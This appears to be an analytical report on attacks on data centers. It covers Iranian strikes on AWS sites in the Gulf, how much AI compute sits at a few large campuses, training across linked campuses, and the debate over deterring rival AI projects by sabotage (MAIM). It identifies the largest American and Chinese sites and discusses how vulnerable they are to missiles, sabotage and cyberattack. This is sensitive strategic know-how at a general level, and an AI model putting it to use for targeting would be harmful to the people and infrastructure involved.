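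Bloomberg checked the claim against Sentinel-2 images, which showed damage at both sites but not how much, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon data centers hit in Iran strikes, satellite images show*. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l'Iran a bien détruit les data centers d'Amazon* reports that sharper images were hard to get because the US government had asked two American companies, Planet Labs and Vantor, to limit what they released. The July strikes reveal little about how well a data center withstands a cruise missile, because Amazon's Bahrain region was already down and BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reports no new disruption on the AWS status page.

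Iran has also threatened sites it is not known to have hit. The day before the April strike, the Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies in the region, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. The video naming Stargate UAE followed in April. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that the Guards also claimed that month to have hit a data center in Dubai linked to Oracle. No public evidence shows that Iran has damaged a dedicated AI campus.

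### The state of repairs

On 15 September, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. Most customers had already moved or had backups. After the first strike, Bahrain's customers had about a month to copy their data before the region was lost, and AWS had urged them to do so.

AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones. One of them was running normally in early March, and AWS has not explained publicly why that zone now counts as affected. The company is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strikes, AWS still listed the local services in both regions as disrupted in its log.

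### Iran's reasons and US military use

Iran's main stated reason for the strikes is that the data centers help its enemies fight. In March, state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supports the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). In April, the Revolutionary Guards said they were attacking data centers that supported "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations. In July, according to the trade publication Capacity, they also gave retaliation as a reason, calling the strike a response to an American attack on Darkhovin, where Iran is building a nuclear power plant.

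The US military uses AWS, but no public evidence shows that it used the damaged buildings. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* says the military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS and has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations. Republic World mentions reports that American forces used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and says such models usually run on secure AWS servers. Neither source says this work ran in the Gulf. Amazon has separate regions inside the United States for classified government work, so the most sensitive systems were probably never in Bahrain or the UAE.

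Iran may have believed its claim anyway or wanted to frighten investors. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off."

### What the strikes show about AI campuses

The strikes on Amazon's data centers are weak evidence about how a gigawatt campus in Indiana or Inner Mongolia would fare. Iran attacked cloud sites a short distance across the Gulf, and it fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. A campus deep inside a large, defended country would be much harder to reach.

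According to the Wall Street Journal, AI data centers also tend to be far larger than the cloud facilities that Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. But a small warhead would damage a smaller share of a larger campus. Amazon plans 30 buildings at New Carlisle, for example, so a fire in one might leave most of the others intact. The Gulf strikes don't show how many of those buildings would have to shut down during repairs.

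But each damaged building would cost more. The same article estimates that AI capacity costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt, including the servers. If fire or water ruined 1% of a gigawatt campus, replacing that part would cost about $500 million.

The consequences for users would differ too. A bank needs its records and has to stay online all day, but it can usually rent enough ordinary servers in another country. An AI developer can resume training from a saved copy of its model, but would struggle to find several hundred thousand spare chips.

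The eight-month outage also doesn't show how long repairs would take in peacetime. AWS was working while Iran was still threatening its buildings, and Iran later attacked some of them again. Rebuilding quickly would have put new equipment at risk, and most customers had already moved to other regions. A company repairing a site after a single attack might work much faster.

Some of the findings probably apply to AI campuses. A fire may force any data center to cut its power, and water can ruin AI servers as easily as ordinary ones. AP also notes that the guards, fences and cameras at AWS sites are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. American campuses rely on much the same protection.

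### What has changed since

The main response so far has been to move work out of the Gulf. AWS suspended some billing and told customers to use regions in the United States, Europe or Asia. The UAE, which normally has strict rules about keeping data in the country, has let some organisations move theirs abroad. But in August, Amazon and Microsoft each said they would still open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year.

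Governments are also considering how to protect new sites. Emirati plans for the Stargate UAE campus combine dispersal, stronger or underground buildings, and air defence. These measures protect against different threats, and no attack has yet tested them at a data center.

Amazon had already spread out the AWS zones in its UAE region, but this did not keep the region running, because Iran disabled two of them in less than 18 hours. Spreading a campus across the UAE would therefore help more against an isolated attack than against a sustained campaign. Copies of data in Europe were much safer, but moving AI chips there would defeat the purpose of building in the Gulf.

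*Hardening* means making a building more resistant to blast and fire, or putting it underground. It could protect the chips, which are the most expensive part of the site, but a power cut could still stop them from working. The Wall Street Journal article says building underground would add to an already enormous cost, but gives no figure.

*Local air defence* means placing radars, jammers or interceptors near the site. A Patriot battery costs little compared with a large campus, but each of its interceptors costs millions of dollars, while the drones Iran usually uses cost tens of thousands. A large drone attack could therefore exhaust the defender's missiles at low cost to the attacker. This may be why Emirati officials have discussed systems designed to stop drones.

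Less is publicly known about insurers, including how their prices or terms have changed since March. Commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners who want that protection have to buy it separately.

Experts disagree about whether the Gulf is still worth the expense. The Gulf had been offering cheap energy and easy construction, but Aaron Bartnick, a technology official in the Biden White House, said the war had "flipped a lot of that math on its head". Companies still building there are betting that the war will end, and strengthening a Gulf project could be cheaper and faster than starting again elsewhere.

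Scaled up from 100 MW, the Carnegie model's estimate of the loss from a year's delay is about $5.5 billion per gigawatt. If moving a gigawatt project out of the Gulf would delay it by a year, protecting it in place would be cheaper as long as the protection cost less than roughly $5.5 billion, or 11% of a $50 billion budget. The real limit is lower, because even a well-protected site in the Gulf would be more likely to be attacked than one in Ohio.

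## How much compute is concentrated at a few sites

Distance and defences affect whether an attack reaches a data center. How much compute the country loses if an attack succeeds depends on how widely its compute is spread. A country with 100 equally sized sites loses 1% of its compute if it loses one, while a country with five loses 20%.

### The five largest sites

Colossus 2, Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta had a total of about 4.85 million H100e at the end of November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The top five sites on its list three days earlier totaled 4.4 million. Most of the increase came from a higher estimate for Colossus 2.

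Dividing 4.85 million by 20 million H100e, the usual figure for the world stock, greatly overstates the share at 24%, because the 20 million dates from the end of 2025. That figure also includes chips that were still waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running at that time, assuming chips take three months to install.

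If the 16 million kept growing 2.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's figure for recent growth, it would have reached about 38 million by the end of November, and the five sites would have about 13% of that total.

Epoch AI's database provides a check on this that doesn't need a world total. The five sites have 4.4 GW of the database's 15.7 GW of IT power, or 28%. Multiplying that by the database's estimated coverage of 45% also gives 13%, though Epoch AI's range for coverage allows anything from 8% to 22%.

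All five sites are in the United States, which has about 72% of the world's compute, so they hold roughly 18% of the American total. At the recent growth rate, chipmakers would replace that much compute in two or three months, but the buildings and power for the new chips would take much longer.

The share has probably risen a little. The five largest sites at the end of 2025 had about 1.65 million H100e, or 10% of the compute then running, based on Epoch AI's figures from June. Ownership is far more concentrated than location. The five largest owners' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

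A count of sites can overstate or understate how concentrated compute is. One site in Epoch's database can have buildings several kilometres apart, so damage to one building might leave most of the site working. But Epoch lists neighbouring campuses separately if their owners and operators differ. Abilene is due to gain a second campus, for Microsoft's use, that Epoch expects to reach 1.5 million H100e in late 2027. The two Colossus sites in Memphis already have a combined 1.75 million H100e, about 6% of American compute.

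### What one developer depends on

An AI developer can depend on far fewer sites than its country does. The table compares the compute at some known sites with Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's total, both at the end of 2025. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the totals.

| Developer | Known sites | Compute at those sites (H100e) | Developer's total (H100e) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
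| SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 and 2 | 550,000 | 615,000 | 89% (79–100%) |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 500,000 | 1,190,000 | 42% (29–59%) |
| OpenAI | Abilene | 250,000 | 1,743,000 | 14% (11–20%) |

SpaceXAI was the most concentrated, with nearly all its compute in Memphis. It now rents out Colossus 1, so its own work probably depends even more heavily on Colossus 2.

OpenAI's share is a minimum, because OpenAI probably also uses Fairwater Atlanta. If it had used all of that campus, the two sites would have supplied 36% of its compute. Google's compute is much more spread out. The company's largest known site at the time, in New Albany, Ohio, had about 210,000 H100e, or 5% of the roughly 4 million Google had running.

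Anthropic probably depends less on New Carlisle, Indiana, than it used to, even though the site there has grown. In May, Epoch AI expected Anthropic's compute to roughly quadruple during 2026, which would bring it to about 4.8 million H100e. New Carlisle's 818,000 H100e would then be about 17% of the total.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten months, which means they grow by factors of 3.3 and 2.3 a year. Compute grows faster because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

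The compute at the largest site has been growing 3.3x a year, which is faster than in the past. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, a growth rate of about 2.5x a year. The world's total compute has also been growing more slowly, at 2.6x a year. If the largest site and the world total keep growing at these rates, the largest site's share will rise by about a quarter each year, from roughly 4% now to 5% in late 2027.

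Construction plans suggest that the trend will slow. If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would rise from 1.475 million H100e to about 5.3 million by January 2028. In June, Epoch AI expected the largest site in January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. The later projection of 4.1 million for Hyperion is still well below 5.3 million. Developers could still announce larger sites, but they have little time left to build one by then.

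### Inference and power limits

Inference, which made up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, is the easiest work to spread across many sites. National rules about where data must stay and the need to use whatever capacity is available are probably stronger reasons to do this than the usual one, which is to be close to users. Distance adds little to a chatbot's response time, because a signal takes about 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 km of fibre, while a chatbot often takes several seconds to finish an answer. Closeness matters more for voice conversations and for controlling machines.

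Limited power could eventually force developers to split even a single training run across sites. Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, forecast that training one leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest campus Epoch expects by 2028, would draw about 2.7 GW including cooling.

For the next year or so, a single site should have enough compute for the largest training run. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e if trends continued. In June, it forecast that a single campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million in November 2027. However, a company may not want to give a whole campus to one run, and Epoch AI notes that operators can divide a site among many jobs and users. Linking campuses would let a developer combine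 spare capacity from several sites.

### How training works across linked campuses

The usual method gives each campus a complete copy of the model and a different batch of training examples. At each step, every campus computes small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. The campuses then exchange these adjustments, average them and apply the same result, so all the copies stay identical.

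The loss from splitting training between two campuses depends mainly on bandwidth. If a model has a trillion parameters and the adjustment to each one takes two bytes, each campus has to send the other 2 terabytes per step. If the calculations in a step take 20 seconds and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, the losses are as follows.

| Speed of the link (terabits per second) | Time to exchange adjustments | Share of time the chips wait |
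|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 seconds | 44% |
| 10 | 1.6 seconds | 7% |
| 100 | 0.16 seconds | Under 1% |

Developers can reduce the wait by sending the first adjustments while the chips are still calculating the rest. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry tens of terabits per second, so a fast link is feasible, though expensive.

Delay is a smaller problem if the campuses communicate only once per step. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, are about 1,000 km apart, so a signal takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel between them, which is negligible in a 20-second step. Delay would matter much more if Microsoft split a single copy of the model between the sites, because chips that share a copy must exchange results many times per step. A thousand round trips of 10 milliseconds would add 10 seconds to each step. Developers therefore keep each copy within one campus.

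Microsoft announced in late 2025 that it had linked the Fairwater sites with a dedicated network so they could work on the same job. Together they have about 1.2 million H100e according to Epoch's latest figures, somewhat less than Colossus 2 alone. There is little public evidence of how often Microsoft trains across both sites or how much efficiency it loses when it does.

Google has done this for longer. It trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers, according to its 2023 technical report. Each group of chips held a copy of the model, and Google's network was fast enough to keep the groups synchronized. The report does not give the distances between the data centers, so it does not show that the method works equally well over 1,000 km.

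Campuses can also communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. With eight groups, the method matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. But the largest model in those experiments had 400 million parameters, and frontier models are thousands of times larger.

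Spreading a training run across linked campuses limits the damage from losing one, since the others still have the whole model and can continue more slowly. But it also means a cut cable can interrupt the run while every chip is still working.

### China's claim of 98% efficiency

In December 2025, China switched on the Future Network Test Facility, a network that connects data centers in 40 cities across about 2,000 km. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the AI hardware installer Introl, repeats a claim that the connected computers are 98% as efficient as a single data center.

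That claim can be traced to news reports but not to any published test. Introl credits the 98% figure to Chinese media and cites Interesting Engineering, a news site. Its more detailed figures come from a South China Morning Post interview with Liu Yunjie, the project's director. The claim probably originated with the project.

Liu said each step in training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters took about 16 seconds on the network and would have taken over 20 seconds longer without it. These figures compare the new network with an ordinary one, not with a single data center, so they do not establish the 98%.

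His other example was a transfer of 72 terabytes in under 1.6 hours, which he said would have taken 699 days on the regular internet. The transfer ran at about 100 gigabits per second, which is fast but commercially available. His 699-day figure implies a regular internet speed of about 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections.

At 100 gigabits per second, exchanging the adjustments for a model with 200 billion parameters would take about 32 seconds, twice as long as the whole step in Liu's example. Unless most of the chips were in one place, the training test must have used faster links, compressed the adjustments or exchanged them less often. The 98% figure could also describe many separate jobs sharing the network, which is much easier than splitting one training run. Efficient training over 2,000 km is possible in principle, but these figures are poor evidence that China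 has achieved it.

### Why China's largest known site is so small

Colossus 2 has 12 times as much compute as VNET Bayin, which has 123,000 H100e and is the largest Chinese site with a published estimate. Most of this gap reflects China's smaller supply of chips, since the United States has about seven times as much AI compute overall. If China's largest site held the same share of national compute as the largest US site does, it would have about 205,000 H100e.

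The remaining gap is less than a factor of two, and either dispersal or missing data could explain it. Many Chinese chips are probably at small local sites. According to Introl, companies and local governments announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024 and had completed at least 150. But outsiders can trace only about a tenth of China's compute to known campuses, and finding one more site of 205,000 H100e would close the gap.

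Size estimates for even the known sites are uncertain enough to change the ranking. In June, Epoch AI listed Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at 130,000 H100e, which would make it larger than VNET Bayin. Epoch has since cut the estimate to 32,000.

China's compute may be more concentrated by town than America's. Ulanqab has about 9% of China's compute, according to official figures, while Memphis has about 6% of America's. The Ulanqab figure is four months newer than the figure for China's total, so the town's true share is probably somewhat lower.

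Chinese compute could also become more concentrated within a few years. If DeepSeek fills its planned 1 GW site in Ulanqab with the Huawei chips it wants to order, the site would have roughly 280,000 H100e. That would be 7–14% of China's compute today, depending on the national estimate used, whereas Colossus 2 has about 5% of America's. The site's share would be smaller by the time it opens, because China's total will have grown.

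## Whether rivals can hold each other's data centers at risk

A country might be able to restrain a rival by threatening its data centers, without ever attacking them. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

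The argument starts from superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state with sole control of such a system might develop weapons no rival could counter, and a state that lost control of one might endanger everybody. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would sabotage a project that seemed close to succeeding, so a state that expected sabotage would hold back.

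The sabotage could escalate from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Unlike nuclear retaliation, it would come before the other side had attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. They hope it would work for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

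The argument that rivals can hold each other's data centers at risk depends on five claims: frontier projects need large sites, rivals can find those sites, they can tell a dangerous project from ordinary use, they can reach it, and hitting it would matter.

### Whether frontier projects need large sites

Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that this may change. Developers could spread training across many sites, or move it to another site after an attack. (Both have worked on AI policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

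Better algorithms could also reduce the need for huge sites. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025 because the company had built it with much less infrastructure than American developers used.

The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because a developer with a large campus can use the same efficiency gains to train a better model. DeepSeek now reportedly plans a gigawatt site. Even with a tenfold efficiency gain, the largest training run that Epoch AI thought possible in late 2027 would still need 250,000 H100e, down from 2.5 million, and 250,000 is nearly as much compute as Colossus 1 has.

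Spreading the work across linked campuses is a more serious problem for MAIM because some developers already do it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal suggested that states might agree to keep their compute centralised for the sake of stability. That would mean choosing to stay vulnerable, which a government that distrusts its rival would find hard to accept.

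### Whether rivals can find the sites

China can find American sites much more easily than the United States can find Chinese ones, at least from public sources. The largest American campuses are on public maps, while only 10–20% of the compute in China can be traced even to a town using open sources. Arnold thinks espionage is also easier for China, because security at American labs is lax and Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. But Chinese companies publish many of their models, which gives foreigners some view of their progress.

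Wildeford and Delaney warn that a state could hide a project, for example underground. A very large campus is difficult to hide because of the power it uses and the heat it gives off, but satellites probably cannot reliably recognise sites below about 10 MW. The claim that rivals can find each other's sites is therefore sound for the largest campuses, but doubtful for a project that needs only 100,000 H100e. Governments know more than the public does, so the US probably knows more about China's sites than open sources suggest.

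### Whether rivals can recognise a dangerous project

A state cannot tell whether a data center is dangerous just by finding it, because the operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and design the next generation of AI the next. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that states would have to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use". Their main example of a destabilizing project is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people.

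Arnold doubts that states could make the distinction reliably or quickly enough. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a new kind of model that needed no unusual construction. The large number of labs and sites makes both errors more likely. Closer spying would help, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too, so the rival has good reason to resist.

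The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published a related critique by David Abecassis, *Refining MAIM* (2025). It argues that a rival has no clear line to watch. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended this. Developers cannot fully predict their own models' abilities, and a foreign government has to judge them from a distance. A state could also advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack.

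Abecassis also finds a circularity in the proposal. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage would let a state demand inspections. But without inspections, the state would not know when to carry out the threat. (As MIRI notes, essays in this series speak for their authors and not for the whole institute.)

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

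The comparison with the power grid only partly answers the critics. The generals were vague about how much damage would bring a nuclear response, but everyone would know if the grid had failed. A data center running automated research might look from outside like any other busy data center. Satellite images and power records cannot show whether anyone has crossed the line. A state needs information from inside the project to know that, which makes the claim about recognition the weakest of the five.

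Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply to the more general complaint that MAIM would make states fearful and prone to mistakes. They say the race itself causes this, because governments would spy on each other and worry about sudden breakthroughs even if nobody had proposed MAIM.

### Whether rivals can reach the sites

In 2025, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published one of the first critiques of MAIM. Their main military objection, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

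The published ranges of weapons support the objection, especially for China. The five largest American campuses are beyond the stated range of China's only conventional intercontinental missile, while American bombers might reach a handful of Chinese sites at great risk. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney adds that the United States could not know that a strike by China's longest-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, was non-nuclear.

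Defenders of MAIM can reply that missiles are only one of its tools. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise poor security at AI labs and a chip supply chain so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years.

*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, similarly judged that relatively cheap sabotage could disable the leading American data centers for months, and that sites under construction probably had the same weaknesses. It also warned that dependence on Chinese components could slow repairs. The public version withholds some details, so outsiders cannot fully check these judgments, but they fit what is known about the sites' guards and fences, which are meant to stop ordinary intruders.

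Sabotage may still disable too little of a country's compute. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips come from several makers and many companies run them, so one piece of malicious software is unlikely to disable most of a country's compute before operators notice and switch the machines off.

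Better security could also make the situation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A state that feared its rival's project would then have no milder way to act against it.

### Whether destroying a site would matter

An attack would probably delay a determined country rather than stop it. Abecassis notes that developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last good copy. He has also taken part in war games in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he has not seen sabotage, or even missile strikes, halt development in a game. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

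Growth in the supply of chips limits how long an attack would set a country back. Suppose a country's stock of AI chips had been growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate, and an attack destroyed half of it. If deliveries continued as planned, the country would have as many chips as before in about five months, or about eight months if it had lost nine-tenths of them.

Replacing the buildings and their power supply would take longer. The first building at Abilene opened 16 months after land clearing began. A war over Taiwan could also stop chip deliveries. But destroying half of American compute would be very difficult, because the five largest sites have only about 18% of it. Even if all 96 sites in Epoch AI's database were in the United States, they would have about 60% of American compute, based on Epoch's central estimate of its coverage.

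A government could also give the surviving chips to its leading developer. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e, while the United States had roughly 14 million. If an attack had destroyed half of the US total, the remaining 7 million or so would have been about four times what OpenAI was using. Other industries would lose their chips, but the project the attacker feared could continue and might grow.

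Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a rival might carry on after sabotage, but argue that sabotage would still be useful because it would signal growing alarm, force the rival to spend money on protection, and steer it away from the riskiest methods. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that deterrence could slow progress for a while but would be unlikely to halt it permanently.

A delay is most valuable if the two sides use it to negotiate. It may be too weak as a punishment, because a state that expects to dominate the world, or fears that its rival will, might accept a year's delay and keep going. Abecassis concludes that the attacker would probably also have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would greatly increase the risk of a wider war.

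### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A rival that could damage a data center might still decide not to, for fear of nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They expect a missile strike on a data center to be even more dangerous for China than a cyberattack. China's leaders might accept the risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear war.

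That review, which was replaced in 2022, referred to attacks on civilian infrastructure in general, not to data centers. China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first rules out an equivalent threat, at least on paper. In 2015, American and Chinese experts agreed at the United Nations that states should not use cyber operations to damage critical infrastructure in peacetime. The rule is voluntary, and it is unclear whether an AI campus counts as critical infrastructure.

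Iran has been much more direct, naming Stargate UAE as a potential target and attacking Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Its attacks show that a government at war may treat commercial data centers as targets, but they are weak evidence about whether China or the United States would strike in peacetime over a rival's progress in AI.

Mazarr sees little sign that either government currently thinks as MAIM predicts. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. These attitudes could change. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

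In his review, Delaney tries to estimate the chance that MAIM would work. He assumes the United States leads and divides the argument into three steps.

| Step | Delaney's probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
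| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Delaney does not give the 17% figure, and all the inputs are personal judgments. But the 17% deserves as much weight as the 25%, since it includes the scenarios most likely to lead to a major war.

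### Remote sites or dispersed ones

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose building large AI data centers away from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer civilians, which might reduce the pressure to retaliate. As an option for people who favour MAIM, Delaney suggests also keeping the sites away from important military and civilian infrastructure.

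Developers have followed this advice only by accident. They chose Ulanqab and New Carlisle for land and power, while the Colossus sites are in Memphis and Meta's Prometheus is in a suburb of Columbus, Ohio. Even if a campus is far from houses, damage to a substation it shares with a town could cut power to homes and hospitals. In northern China, sites far from large cities may be closer to nuclear missile silos, where a strike would be easier to mistake for an attack on the silos.

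Remote siting would reduce casualties, but an incoming missile would be just as alarming because the defender could not tell what kind of warhead it carried. Remote siting would therefore help more with sabotage on the ground than with missile strikes. A moral objection is that making an attack less deadly makes it easier to order. Supporters of MAIM could answer that a threat deters only if the other side believes it might be carried out. Even so, a government would find it hard to tell voters that it had put the country's most expensive machines where a rival would be least reluctant to destroy them.

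Two 2026 proposals by the RAND critics recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr, who calls his proposal "Resilient Equilibrium", expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so a rival would never face a single moment when it had to attack or submit. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make such attacks less likely to work. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

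| Decision | To support MAIM | To support resilience (Mazarr) |
|---|---|---|
| Where to build | In remote places | Dispersed, with some parts concealed |
| Physical protection | Avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation | Harden sites and defend them actively |
| Cybersecurity | Stop short of the highest level, so that rivals can see in and cyberattacks still work | Raise it radically |
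| Message to rivals | Explain which projects would provoke sabotage | Promise not to attack first |

A government can carry out much of Mazarr's plan alone, and would want to do some of it anyway to protect against accidents, criminals and terrorists. The plan's weakness is that concealment leaves rivals knowing less about each other's AI projects. If Mazarr is wrong and a sudden breakthrough is possible, a state with less information may assume the worst. To reduce this danger, he recommends better intelligence on Chinese AI, but China would presumably be hiding its sites at the same time.

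### Using visibility to check an agreement

The information a state would use to target a rival's data centers can also help it check that the rival is keeping an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking that declared data centers are doing what their owners say, and checking that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. Satellite images and power records mainly help find hidden sites. To check declared sites, inspectors would need devices on the network between chips, power sensors or security features in the chips.

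These tools could partly solve Arnold's problem with espionage, because they are meant to confirm that a project follows the rules without revealing its models or code. Most still need years of development or testing, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

Abecassis suggests moving the line to something easier to observe, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centers. A limit on the size of each site would be based on something outsiders can already see, but it would now be very demanding. A limit of 100,000 H100e per site would have exceeded the largest campus Epoch AI knew of in August 2024, which had 80,000. Today that limit would be less than a tenth of the size of Colossus 2, and the United States would have to shut down, divide or closely monitor most of its best-known AI campuses. Abecassis accepts that earlier limits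 would delay some of AI's benefits.

Supporters and critics of MAIM mostly agree that verification is worth developing. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept verification. Delaney recommends researching it whether or not one favours MAIM, because without it each side would fear a secret breakout by the other and be tempted to move first. Wildeford and Delaney see the lack of trust between Washington and Beijing as the obstacle.

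An agreement to declare data center sites would also leave each side with a better list of targets if the agreement collapsed. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this risk when they exchanged the locations of their missile bases under the START treaty, but they also had missiles on submarines and mobile launchers that could survive an attack, whereas a gigawatt campus cannot move. China would give up more secrecy than the United States by declaring its sites, since the largest American ones are already public. It might therefore want something in return, such as access to chips or a promise that no one would attack its declared sites.
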